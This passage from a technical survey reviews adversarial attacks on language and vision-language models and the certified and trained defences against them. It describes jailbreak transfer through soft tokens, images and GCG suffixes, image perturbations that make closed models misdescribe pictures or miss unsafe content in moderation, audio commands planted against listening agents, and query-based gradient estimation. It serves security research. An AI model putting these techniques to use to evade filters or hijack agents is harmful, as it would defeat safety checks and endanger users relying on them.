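
where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A ratio of 1 means the attack works equally well on both networks, 0 means it does nothing to the second, and a negative ratio means it pushes the second the wrong way. For a random rotation, R is negative half the time, and its average size is about √(2/πH). At 4,096 dimensions, the length of the vectors in Llama 2 7B, that comes to about 0.012. The chance that the ratio is even as large as 0.1 in either direction is below three in a billion.

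Real models probably differ less than this. They are trained on overlapping data and often share a design, so their internal vectors needn't be randomly rotated copies of each other. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the idea on trained networks, beginning with ten image classifiers that had the same design and differed only in their random initial weights. Optimised changes to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the ones they were built on, or slightly less. Optimised changes to the vectors inside the network rarely worked on another classifier, although changes at the first layer sometimes did.

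Pixels and internal vectors can both be changed in very small steps, which makes an attack easy to find but doesn't prevent it from transferring. Transfer depends on whether two models respond to the altered numbers in the same way, and classifiers trained on the same pictures respond much more similarly to pixels than to each other's internal vectors.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues trained 80 soft tokens to jailbreak one model, then put them in front of requests to other models that use vectors of the same length, since a model can't process any other length. They tested eight models in three groups and repeated each attack five times. The soft tokens varied a lot in how well they jailbroke the original model, but even the strong ones almost never made another model more harmful. Some did transfer between models whose vectors lined up closely.

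They also used text alone to attack the Prismatic models, on which Schaeffer and colleagues' images had failed to transfer. They optimized a suffix with GCG against two models at a time and tested it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across those 14 models. Transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model, while the image encoder made little difference.

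The theory fits this result if an image acts on the language model more like a change to its internal vectors than like ordinary input. Developers train each adapter for a particular language model, so two models may represent the same picture with quite different vectors. Gupta and colleagues did produce image jailbreaks that transferred, but only between models whose vectors aligned closely after the adapter.

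### Closed models that misdescribe altered pictures

Several 2026 papers report high success rates for image attacks on closed commercial models, but these attacks have a different goal from those discussed above. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph, such as a dog on a beach, and a target picture, such as a market scene. The attacker changes the photograph slightly until open image encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for the target, then asks a closed model to describe the altered photograph. The attack succeeds if the description fits the market scene.

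The encoders are mostly versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker doesn't need the closed model's weights and doesn't query that model during the optimisation.

The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches the two pictures both as wholes and part by part. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. It succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs: 55.7% with GPT-5.6-Luna, 59.6% with GPT-5.6-Terra, 61.4% with GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

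Three other groups ran nearly the same test with different attacks: Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*; Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*; and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. All four groups tested their attacks on GPT-5.4, allowed changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, and ran M-Attack, an earlier method, for comparison.

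| Study | Open models used to build the attack | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | The study's own attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | 23.4% | 44.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | 3 | 29.1% | 77.2% |

M-Attack scored about the same in all four studies, so the higher rates in the last column probably come more from better attacks than from easier tests. The attacks also work on models from other companies. Yuan and colleagues reached 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, and Nie and colleagues averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models.

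The scoring is generous, however. The closed model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and another language model rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 counts as success, which mostly requires the descriptions to share a main subject. In Jia and colleagues' August test, the average similarity across all pairs was 0.542. The successful two-thirds averaged at most 0.542 / 0.667, or about 0.81, even if every failed pair scored zero. A stricter threshold would therefore lower the success rates, perhaps by a lot.

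Success also depends on using several open encoders. When Yuan and colleagues built their attack on only one, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. A tighter limit on pixel changes weakens attacks less. Nie and colleagues averaged a success rate of 81.4% on six commercial models with changes of up to 16/255, and 47.7% when they halved that limit.

Letting the model reason for longer before answering made little difference to Yuan and colleagues' attack. They suggest that the damage happens when the model first processes the picture, so later reasoning starts from false evidence.

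### Misdescription is different from harmful compliance

A model that describes a picture of a dog as a market is still doing the task the user asked for, and it hasn't broken any rule about what it may say. The mistake doesn't help someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, but it can be dangerous when other people rely on the model's descriptions of images.

Nie and colleagues tested one such case, in which a model had to decide whether a picture contained unsafe content. They altered pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. Averaged over the four categories, the alterations cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified their verdicts by describing harmless scenes, such as a decorated kitchen.

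The difference in goal may explain why misdescription transfers when jailbreaks don't. To cause a misdescription, the attacker has to make one picture resemble another, and image encoders have all learned to extract roughly the same things from pictures. Nie and colleagues compared the vectors that CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open multimodal models produced for 1,000 photographs, and found strong similarity in the later layers. Their measure ignores rotation, so two encoders can score high on it even if their vectors have unrelated coordinates. By Gupta and colleagues' argument, a change to the pixels could transfer between two such encoders even though a change to the vectors would not.

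A jailbreak image, by contrast, must produce vectors that stop a particular language model from refusing, and no ordinary picture has that meaning. The search probably finds vectors that exploit details of one adapter and one language model. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of experiments, and no single study has tested both goals on the same hidden models with equal effort.

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) does report image jailbreaks that transferred to closed models. The images draw the model's attention towards themselves and away from its system instructions and the markers that structure the conversation. On Qwen-VL, the open model used to build the images, the attack succeeded on 94.4% of requests in one benchmark. The paper reports that images built on Qwen-VL also succeeded 52.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, while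 an earlier attack stayed below 12%.

If these figures hold up, the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found are due partly to their choice of objective and partly to the nature of images. An attack on something most chat models share, such as their reliance on the start of the conversation, might transfer between models more easily than one that only raises the probability of particular answers. But the paper's limitations section notes that the method was evaluated with access to gradients, and leaves extending it to models with hidden weights for future work. The closed models in the test were also much older than those in the misdescription studies.

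Another image built for transfer did poorly when a different group tested it. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) tested the published image from an attack called UltraBreak, which was optimised on Qwen2-VL, on three newer open models. The average score for useful answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.06 to 0.10. On a second benchmark, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.3% to 12.7%.

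Text attacks offer a better comparison for harmful compliance. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) search for a prompt that produces any reply with the harmful meaning, rather than a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is". The search adds a few words at a time while keeping the prompt fluent. They argue that fluent prompts should transfer better because different models interpret fluent text more similarly than gibberish.

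The strongest version of the attack succeeded on 46.67% of harmful requests with GPT-4.1 and 18.67% with GPT-5. Every earlier method tested on GPT-5 scored 0%, including GCG suffixes built on open models. Success on GPT-5 rose from 1.67% when the attack added one token at a time to 18.67% when it added up to four. The result understates how often the model complied, because the hosting service's content filter stopped some replies that had begun to do so.

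GPT-5's 18.67% and the 44.5% to 77.2% for misdescription on GPT-5.4 measure different failures on different models, so they don't show that images are the stronger way to jailbreak a closed model. For harmful compliance, the evidence that attacks can transfer is broader for text than for images, but transferring either kind to a well-defended model is still difficult.

### Pictures and sound planted by other people

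Content planted by a third party may be compressed, cropped or played through a loudspeaker before it reaches the model. Misdescription attacks still work after some of these changes. Jia and colleagues applied common image treatments to 100 altered pictures and sent them to six commercial models.

| Treatment before the model received the picture | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
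| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Colour reduced to 4 bits per channel | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 73.7% |
| Median filter over 3-by-3 blocks | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained network that cleans pictures | 58.7% |

Compression at this quality is therefore weak protection. Resizing is harder to judge from these experiments because the source pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, far below the sizes at which Anthropic and OpenAI shrink images, so the services probably did not shrink them. Most of these attacks optimise over random crops or rescaled versions, which should help them survive resizing, but a large screenshot that a service shrinks would be a harder test.

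Bissenali and colleagues designed an attack that puts a patterned frame around the user's photograph and leaves the photograph itself readable. They found a direction in the model's internal vectors that controls some behaviour, such as refusing or flattering the user, and tuned the frame until it pushed the vectors along that direction. Once trained, a frame works on new photographs and new questions. Across nine open models that accept images, the attack raised the average score for useful answers to harmful requests from 0.05 to 0.39. On three audio models, short clips played before the user's speech raised the score from 0.02 to 0.31.

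The researchers applied random compression, noise and blur while training the frames, so that the frames would still work after such treatment. A defender can still suppress a frame with stronger compression or blur, but this also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Building a frame requires the weights of the target model or a close relative. A frame that made one open model quietly underperform also cut accuracy by 21 to 39 points on versions that others had fine-tuned for mathematics and coding. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that image attacks can transfer between close relatives. Hidden weights may therefore protect a company less if it fine-tunes an open model than if it trains its own, though an attacker would have to know or guess which open model the company started from.

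Sound can reach an assistant without any action by the user. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that listen continuously and can operate a phone or other software. The attacker plays a spoken command while the user is talking. Some recordings are outside the range of human hearing, some resemble background noise, and others are audible but hard to follow, for example because they are very fast or in another language. The command may begin with words that make it sound like an update to the current task.

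The attacks don't need gradients or an open model, because they rely on speech that the agent understands but the user misses or ignores. Liu and colleagues tested 11 agents with 2,160 recordings. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted command 69.10% of the time on average. The agents ran in a sandbox, where the researchers recorded which tools they tried to use, so a real product that asks for confirmation might stop many of these actions. The researchers also ran selected attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in agent, in real settings with human volunteers.

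As a defence, they separated the overlapping voices and checked whether the command came from the same speaker as the rest of the request. The check detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when many people were talking.

Roh and colleagues had to optimise a signal to make their altered recordings, which survived compression. The planted commands show that attackers can sometimes skip this step. A provider could not stop either attack by closing its embedding interface, because both arrive as sound.

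### What an attacker could learn by sending vectors and reading replies

If a closed model accepted vectors, an attacker could search for an attack by trial and error on the model itself, as well as transfer one from another model. Nie and colleagues distinguish query attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores from those that see only its final decision. This distinction also matters for language models, because a service may or may not report token probabilities.

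Suppose that it does, and that the attacker can calculate the loss L for any input from those probabilities. They can estimate the slope for one number in the input by changing it by a small amount h:

slope ≈ (L(x + h) − L(x)) / h.

Estimating the gradient this way takes one query for each number, plus one for the starting point. Schwinn and colleagues used up to 20 soft tokens on Llama 2, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a full gradient for 20 tokens would take 20 × 4,096 + 1 = 81,921 queries. Their attack needed nine steps on average to get the target opening. Copying it this way would therefore take about 737,000 queries, while someone with the weights would need nine backward passes.

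Attackers can spend fewer queries on each step by testing random directions. They choose a random vector u, move the input slightly along it and then slightly against it, and compare the losses:

g ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h × u.

Averaging many of these estimates gives a rough gradient. With 81,920 numbers to tune, 1,000 random directions would take 2,000 queries and give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.11. A step in that direction makes much less progress than a step along the true gradient, so the attacker needs many more steps. Unless the loss depends mainly on a few directions, the extra steps use up most of the queries saved on each step.

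Whether these attacks work may well depend on a few directions. Saglam and Kalogerias' rough gradient estimates were enough to make flagged replies safe, usually within two steps, though steering towards harm may be harder. An attacker could also tune one soft token instead of 20, which would reduce the number of queries needed for a full gradient to 4,097.

An open model may not reveal the best directions for attacking a hidden one. In Gupta and colleagues' randomly rotated networks, the first network's best direction works no better on the second than a random direction. Both have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.012 with the second network's best direction. An open model would help much more if the hidden model were a fine-tuned version of it.

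Hiding the token probabilities makes the search far more expensive. The attacker must then estimate how likely a reply is by asking for it repeatedly. Suppose the model begins with the wanted opening in 1% of its replies, and a small change to a vector raises this to 1.1%. To detect the difference at twice its standard error, the attacker would need

N ≈ 4 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989] / 0.001² ≈ 83,000

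replies to each of the two inputs. With exact probabilities, one query for each would do. If the opening appears only once in a million replies, the attacker may see nothing but refusals and have no slope to follow at all.

Detecting a change that raised the rate from 1% to 5% would take only about 144 replies to each input. An attacker who can't see probabilities therefore does better with large changes, but relying on them gives up much of the advantage vectors have over tokens. If the service always returns the most likely reply, the problem resembles the rounding in an image tokenizer. Small changes to the vector usually leave the reply unchanged, until one suddenly alters it.

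An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can still have another model score each reply for how close it comes to helping, much as Saglam and Kalogerias used scores from a moderation service. A reply that refuses but explains part of the topic would score higher than a flat refusal, so the scores could guide the search long before the model complies.

Attacks that use only a classifier's decision often start from an input that already fools it, then shrink its difference from the original until people can't notice it. This helps someone who has to disguise a picture, but it's of little use to a user seeking a jailbreak, who doesn't need to disguise anything and would already have succeeded by finding the starting input.

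An attacker who can only query a model can already estimate gradients through the pixels if the service accepts images. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has 150,528 numbers, more than 20 soft tokens have in Llama 2, though image files round each number and the encoder limits which vectors the pixels can produce. With text, the attacker can use another language model to read each refusal and rewrite the request. Two such methods, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 41.0% and 43.3% of requests with GPT-4.1 in Lian and colleagues' comparison, but on none with GPT-5. A language model that rewrites text can use the meaning of a refusal to decide what to try next, whereas numerical search over vectors reduces each reply to a score.

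These estimates suggest that a vector interface would help an attacker limited to queries less than the white-box results imply, especially if the service hides its probabilities. The estimates cover only simple search methods, and a better method could need far fewer queries. A vector interface would be most concerning on a model like GPT-5, on which most text methods failed, because vectors might elicit behaviour that rewritten requests don't. Hiding probabilities would also make it harder for honest customers to tune their own vectors by sending queries, because they rely on the same signal.

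## What can be proved about bounded changes to each kind of input

A certificate is a proof that a system's decision cannot change for any input within a stated perturbation budget. It holds against every attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an estimate of how many queries an attack needs depends on the search method.

Suppose a filter labels a request x as harmful. A certificate of radius r for that decision means that

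filter(x′) = harmful whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Each certificate covers a single input, so researchers report the share of test inputs they could certify, or the average radius. If the filter wrongly passes a request, a certificate for that decision shows only that the filter will also pass similar requests. The certificate does not cover inputs further than r from x.

Certificates apply only to decisions with a fixed set of possible answers, whereas a chat model writes free text. Much of the work on language models therefore certifies a filter that checks the request. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the model's reply, for example as harmful or harmless, and certifies that classification. The proof holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, as long as its error rate has a known limit.

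### Adding noise to pixels and vectors

Nobody can check a large network's response to every possible small change to its input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by classifying many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returning the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

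R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers, where the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how differently the network can respond to it. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the two answers, with all the wrong answers on the side the attacker is moving towards. For a share p_A of the original cloud to lie on the right side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the shift, the share on the right side is

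Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be proved from these two probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond R.

The radii are small compared with typical image attacks. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

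R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a total change of length √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2, about 38 times the radius. Even a single 8-bit step in every value gives a length of about 1.5. The certificate is more useful against changes to a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to each of 1,000.

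On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise increases the radius but also obscures the picture. At the noise level that worked best for a radius of 3, accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 44%. The number of samples also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, a tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying a change of length 12.2 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

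The proof also applies to embeddings. A provider could add noise to the embeddings of a typed request and certify that small changes to them won't alter a filter's decision. This might cover Li and colleagues' attack, which makes small changes to a harmful request's embeddings, if the certified radius were large enough. But the certificate needs a starting point x that the filter classifies correctly, such as the original request in that attack. A soft prompt that a user has trained from random numbers may have no recognisable request near it.

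### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

Certificates for text usually limit the number of positions an attacker can change, because typed text can't contain a slightly altered token. The limit might allow 20 added tokens, for example, which the attacker can choose freely.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a certificate using a safety filter. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

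Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is then exactly P, so if the filter catches P by itself, erase-and-check also catches P with the suffix, whatever the suffix contains. The proof doesn't rely on random noise or on any assumption about how the filter works.

It also means a tester can measure the guarantee without running an attack, because the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is a lower limit on its rate under attack. The rate on plain requests was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Without the erasures, a version of GCG aimed at DistilBERT reduced its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

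The computation required depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. Harmful requests in the test set averaged about 16 tokens, so a representative example is a 36-token prompt that may contain up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Number of versions the filter must check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

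For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for a suffix, (nd)ᵏ for k separate blocks, and nᵈ for scattered tokens. With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, which averaged about 14 tokens, so the result may not hold for long documents that mention dangerous subjects.

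Erase-and-check can certify safety against longer suffixes than a majority vote can because it flags a prompt if even one shortened version looks harmful. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same versions could certify safety against suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check's one-sided rule makes sense for safety because an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

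### Hiding positions at random

Random masking can cover changes inside the original request as well as additions to it. The system makes many copies of the request, randomly hides each token in each copy with probability β, and runs a detector on what remains. It flags the request if the share of copies classified as harmful reaches a threshold τ.

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability βʳ, the mask hides all r of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen in the original request. At worst, the attack changes the detector's answer on every other copy. If a share p_A of the original's copies looked harmful, the share after the attack is therefore at least

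p_A − (1 − βʳ).

Even if the detector flagged every masked copy of the original input as harmful, it would be guaranteed to flag only a fraction βʳ of the copies after r tokens were changed, where β is the probability of masking each token. A majority vote can therefore certify the result against r changed tokens only if the mask hides all of them more than half the time. For 20 tokens, β would have to be about 0.966, which would leave the detector roughly one token in 30 to read.

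Some tasks can tolerate heavy masking. A film review often has several words that reveal its verdict, while a short harmful request may depend on one or two. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested changes to up to 10% of the words in film reviews and news articles. Its system could use Alpaca, an early open model, to fill in the missing words before classifying a masked text, which increased the share of texts it could certify.

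In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used a very low threshold, τ = 0.000046. They certified safety detectors built from four language models on 50 harmful requests, with β = 0.1. Besides masking, they tried replacing tokens or characters at random. The table gives the average number of changes for which they could prove that the detector would still flag the request.

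| Noise used by the detector | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Estimated limit set by the request's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Randomly replaced tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Randomly replaced characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The last column shows why larger numbers might not be better. Changing "bomb" to "shed" can make a request harmless, and a good detector should then change its decision. Chen, Wei and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens someone could change in each request before its harmful meaning might disappear. By that measure, a sensible certificate could cover little more than two tokens on these short requests.

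When the researchers lengthened each request by repeating it five times, the limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but the masking certificate on Llama 3 reached only 6.84 with β = 0.25. At those settings, no request, however long, could have a masking certificate for more than seven tokens, because 0.25⁷ (about 0.000061) is just above the threshold and 0.25⁸ (about 0.000015) is well below it.

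They also tested a setting closer to a suffix attack. They added padding to the end of the request and applied the noise only to the tokens after the first ten. With β = 0.25, Llama 3's average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random token replacement. Both are too small to cover GCG's usual 20 tokens.

An optimised 20-token attack failed on at least 80% of requests to Llama 3 when masking or random token replacement protected the model. The true worst case lies between the changes the proof covers and the attacks researchers have found. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect it to be much worse than 80%, because randomness can make harmful inputs harder to find without removing them.

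The low threshold is the main weakness of these certificates. At 0.000046, a request counts as harmful if as few as 46 in a million altered copies look harmful. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero on six representative configurations without a suffix. The researchers chose the threshold using harmless prompts but didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. A service would also need tens of thousands of copies per request to expect even one harmful-looking copy at the threshold rate, and the researchers used a million.

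Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a much larger radius for Llama 3 8B, an average of 14.6 tokens against GCG with 70% of the user's tokens left visible. Their mathematics doesn't support that number. If ρ is the probability that the mask hides every altered token, their theorem requires

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ,

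but their proof arrives at p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ). With 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4. No difference between two probabilities can be that large, so the proof certifies no changed tokens at that setting. The fine-tuning that accompanies the method may still help the model resist attacks, but that would be an experimental result.

### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

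*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the chat model's reply to every copy. A judge decides which replies are jailbroken, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority verdict.

The method relies on GCG's suffixes being fragile. When Robey and colleagues replaced 10% of a suffix's characters at random, the attack's success rate fell below 1%. Their guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do.

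Given this assumption, we can calculate how often SmoothLLM stops the attack. Suppose a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. If k is 8, the attack fails on a copy when at least eight of the changes land in the suffix, which happens about 86% of the time. With ten copies, the attack fails on at least half of them about 99.9% of the time, and the user then gets a safe reply.

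Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and found that it rarely holds. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any fixed k. For GCG on Llama 2, the curve they fitted to random character replacement was

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They replaced the strict assumption with a looser one, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes, and estimated ε from experiments with GCG and PAIR.

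This makes the guarantee more realistic, but it still depends on known attacks. An attacker could look for a suffix that still works when it contains spelling mistakes, and a request rewritten in ordinary language may stay readable even with many spelling mistakes. SmoothLLM's guarantee is therefore a prediction about attacks that resemble the measured ones. The character certificates in the table above don't depend on that resemblance, but they cover only two to four characters and apply to a detector with a very low threshold.

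### Soft tokens in a few positions

The proofs for erasing and masking don't assume that the altered positions contain real tokens. They require only that the erased or masked input be the same with and without the attack. This suggests that they extend to soft tokens, as long as the attacker controls only a few positions. The following argument is a derivation that the works discussed here didn't test.

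Suppose a service accepts ordinary text plus up to r soft tokens. If the system hides all r positions, the vectors in them can't affect the result. The masking bound p_A − (1 − βʳ) therefore holds for vectors of any length and direction. With β = 0.25 and the same low threshold, it could cover up to seven soft tokens. Erase-and-check also works for any vectors, and it needs less computation here because the service knows which positions contain them. It can remove them all and run the filter once on the remaining text.

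Several conditions have to hold. The system must hide the vectors before the model mixes information between positions. One way to do this, from Cheng and colleagues, is to stop every later position from attending to the hidden ones. The hidden positions must also look the same to the detector whether or not the attacker used them, so their number and location can't serve as a signal. The masking certificate also requires a detector that can process the vectors left visible in some copies.

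Most importantly, the proof applies only when the harmful request is in the text. It shows that adding soft tokens can't get a request past the filter if the filter would catch it without them. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes something harmless, such as "Please answer the question", and puts the real question in the soft tokens.

A text suffix could also carry a hidden request, but a few tokens leave little room for one. Kuratov and colleagues showed that a single trained vector can hold far more. Limiting the number of positions therefore restricts how much an attacker can say in text but has little effect when the attacker uses vectors. This finding does not establish whether a model would act on a request stored in a vector.

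The argument fails completely for an embedding interface like vLLM's, which lets the user fill every position. Erasing everything the attacker controls then leaves nothing for the filter to check. Masking provides almost no guarantee either. With 16 positions and β = 0.25, the guaranteed share of harmful-looking copies is at most 0.25¹⁶, or about two in ten billion.

### Rewordings and unrestricted vectors

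Neither kind of certificate covers a fluent rewording. A user could ask for much the same information with "How do I pick this lock?" or "Describe how the burglar in my story gets through the door", but the two requests share few tokens in the same positions and their embeddings are far apart, so a certificate for the first gives no information about the second. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee could apply to the rewording as a new starting request, but only if the filter already classifies that rewording as harmful.

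The number of changed tokens can also be a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Replacing one word may turn a dangerous question into an ordinary one, and rewriting a whole paragraph may not change its meaning. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that future certificates may need to measure changes in meaning. Such a measure is hard to define precisely enough for a proof, because deciding whether two requests mean the same thing is much of what the filter has to do.

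No certificate is possible for unrestricted vectors, because the surjectivity theorem implies that someone who can set the vectors at every position of a transformer-based detector can make it give the highest score to the token that means "safe". A provider can limit the length of each vector, but this still allows vectors that are far from any known harmful request.

Discrete inputs have one guarantee with no practical equivalent for pixels. Erase-and-check covers every possible 20-token suffix, including any that GCG could find, with 21 filter calls. Certificates for images cover much smaller changes than image attacks normally make. The advantage comes mainly from knowing where the attacker's additions can be, so a service could get the same guarantee for soft tokens in marked positions. Text also limits how much each position can hold, so an attacker can't hide a long request in a short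 suffix. Text has no better guarantee than vectors against an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt.

A message with both a picture and text would need a combined budget, which is the subject of *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).

Another approach is to prove a limit on the model's output. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for assistants with a narrow job, such as customer support. The method sets an upper limit on the probability that the model produces text outside its subject, even under attack. The limit holds for every input, including prompts that don't resemble any known request, so in principle it could also cover vectors. The method is less suited to a general assistant, which has no narrow subject.

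## How trained defences and longer reasoning hold up against optimised vectors

Certificates cover only a few changed tokens or small changes to vectors, so researchers also train models to resist attacks, without a guarantee, and measure how often attacks still succeed. The standard method is adversarial training, in which they attack the model throughout training and train it to resist. Generating these attacks with GCG is very slow, but attacking the embeddings takes only a few gradient steps, and there is reason to hope that the protection will carry over to typed text.

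### Why resisting vectors might mean resisting tokens

Every typed prompt becomes a sequence of embeddings, so it is also a possible vector input. If a model refuses a harmful request at every point in a region of vector space, it also refuses every typed version whose embeddings lie in that region.

This works only if the region contains the changes that attackers type. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let each embedding in a request move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two vectors of length L at an angle θ are

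L × √(2 − 2 cos θ)

apart. For this distance to be at most 0.1L, cos θ must be at least 0.995, so two tokens would need nearly identical embeddings to fall in the same region. Replacing one word with another will therefore usually leave it. A GCG suffix is outside it for a simpler reason, which is that it adds positions the original request doesn't have.

The model must also refuse throughout the region, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. The training attack follows gradients to find some points where the model doesn't refuse, but it may miss others. Any protection against typed attacks therefore depends on the model generalising beyond the points it trained on, and only experiments can show whether it does.

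### The training objective

Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and δ for the attacker's change. The inner part searches for the most damaging change within the budget ε, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

Xhonneux and colleagues adapted this to chat models as continuous adversarial training, or CAT. For each harmful request, ten gradient steps look for changes to the embeddings that make a particular harmful reply more likely. The method then keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower

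−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | ordinary request).

The first two terms push the model towards refusing and away from the harmful reply. The third stops it from learning to refuse everything. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same combination of a safety loss and a usefulness loss.

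An earlier method, R2D2, ran GCG inside the training loop. It needed 2,570 forward and backward passes to build each attack, compared with 20 for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 used 299 times as much computation as CAT over a whole training run.

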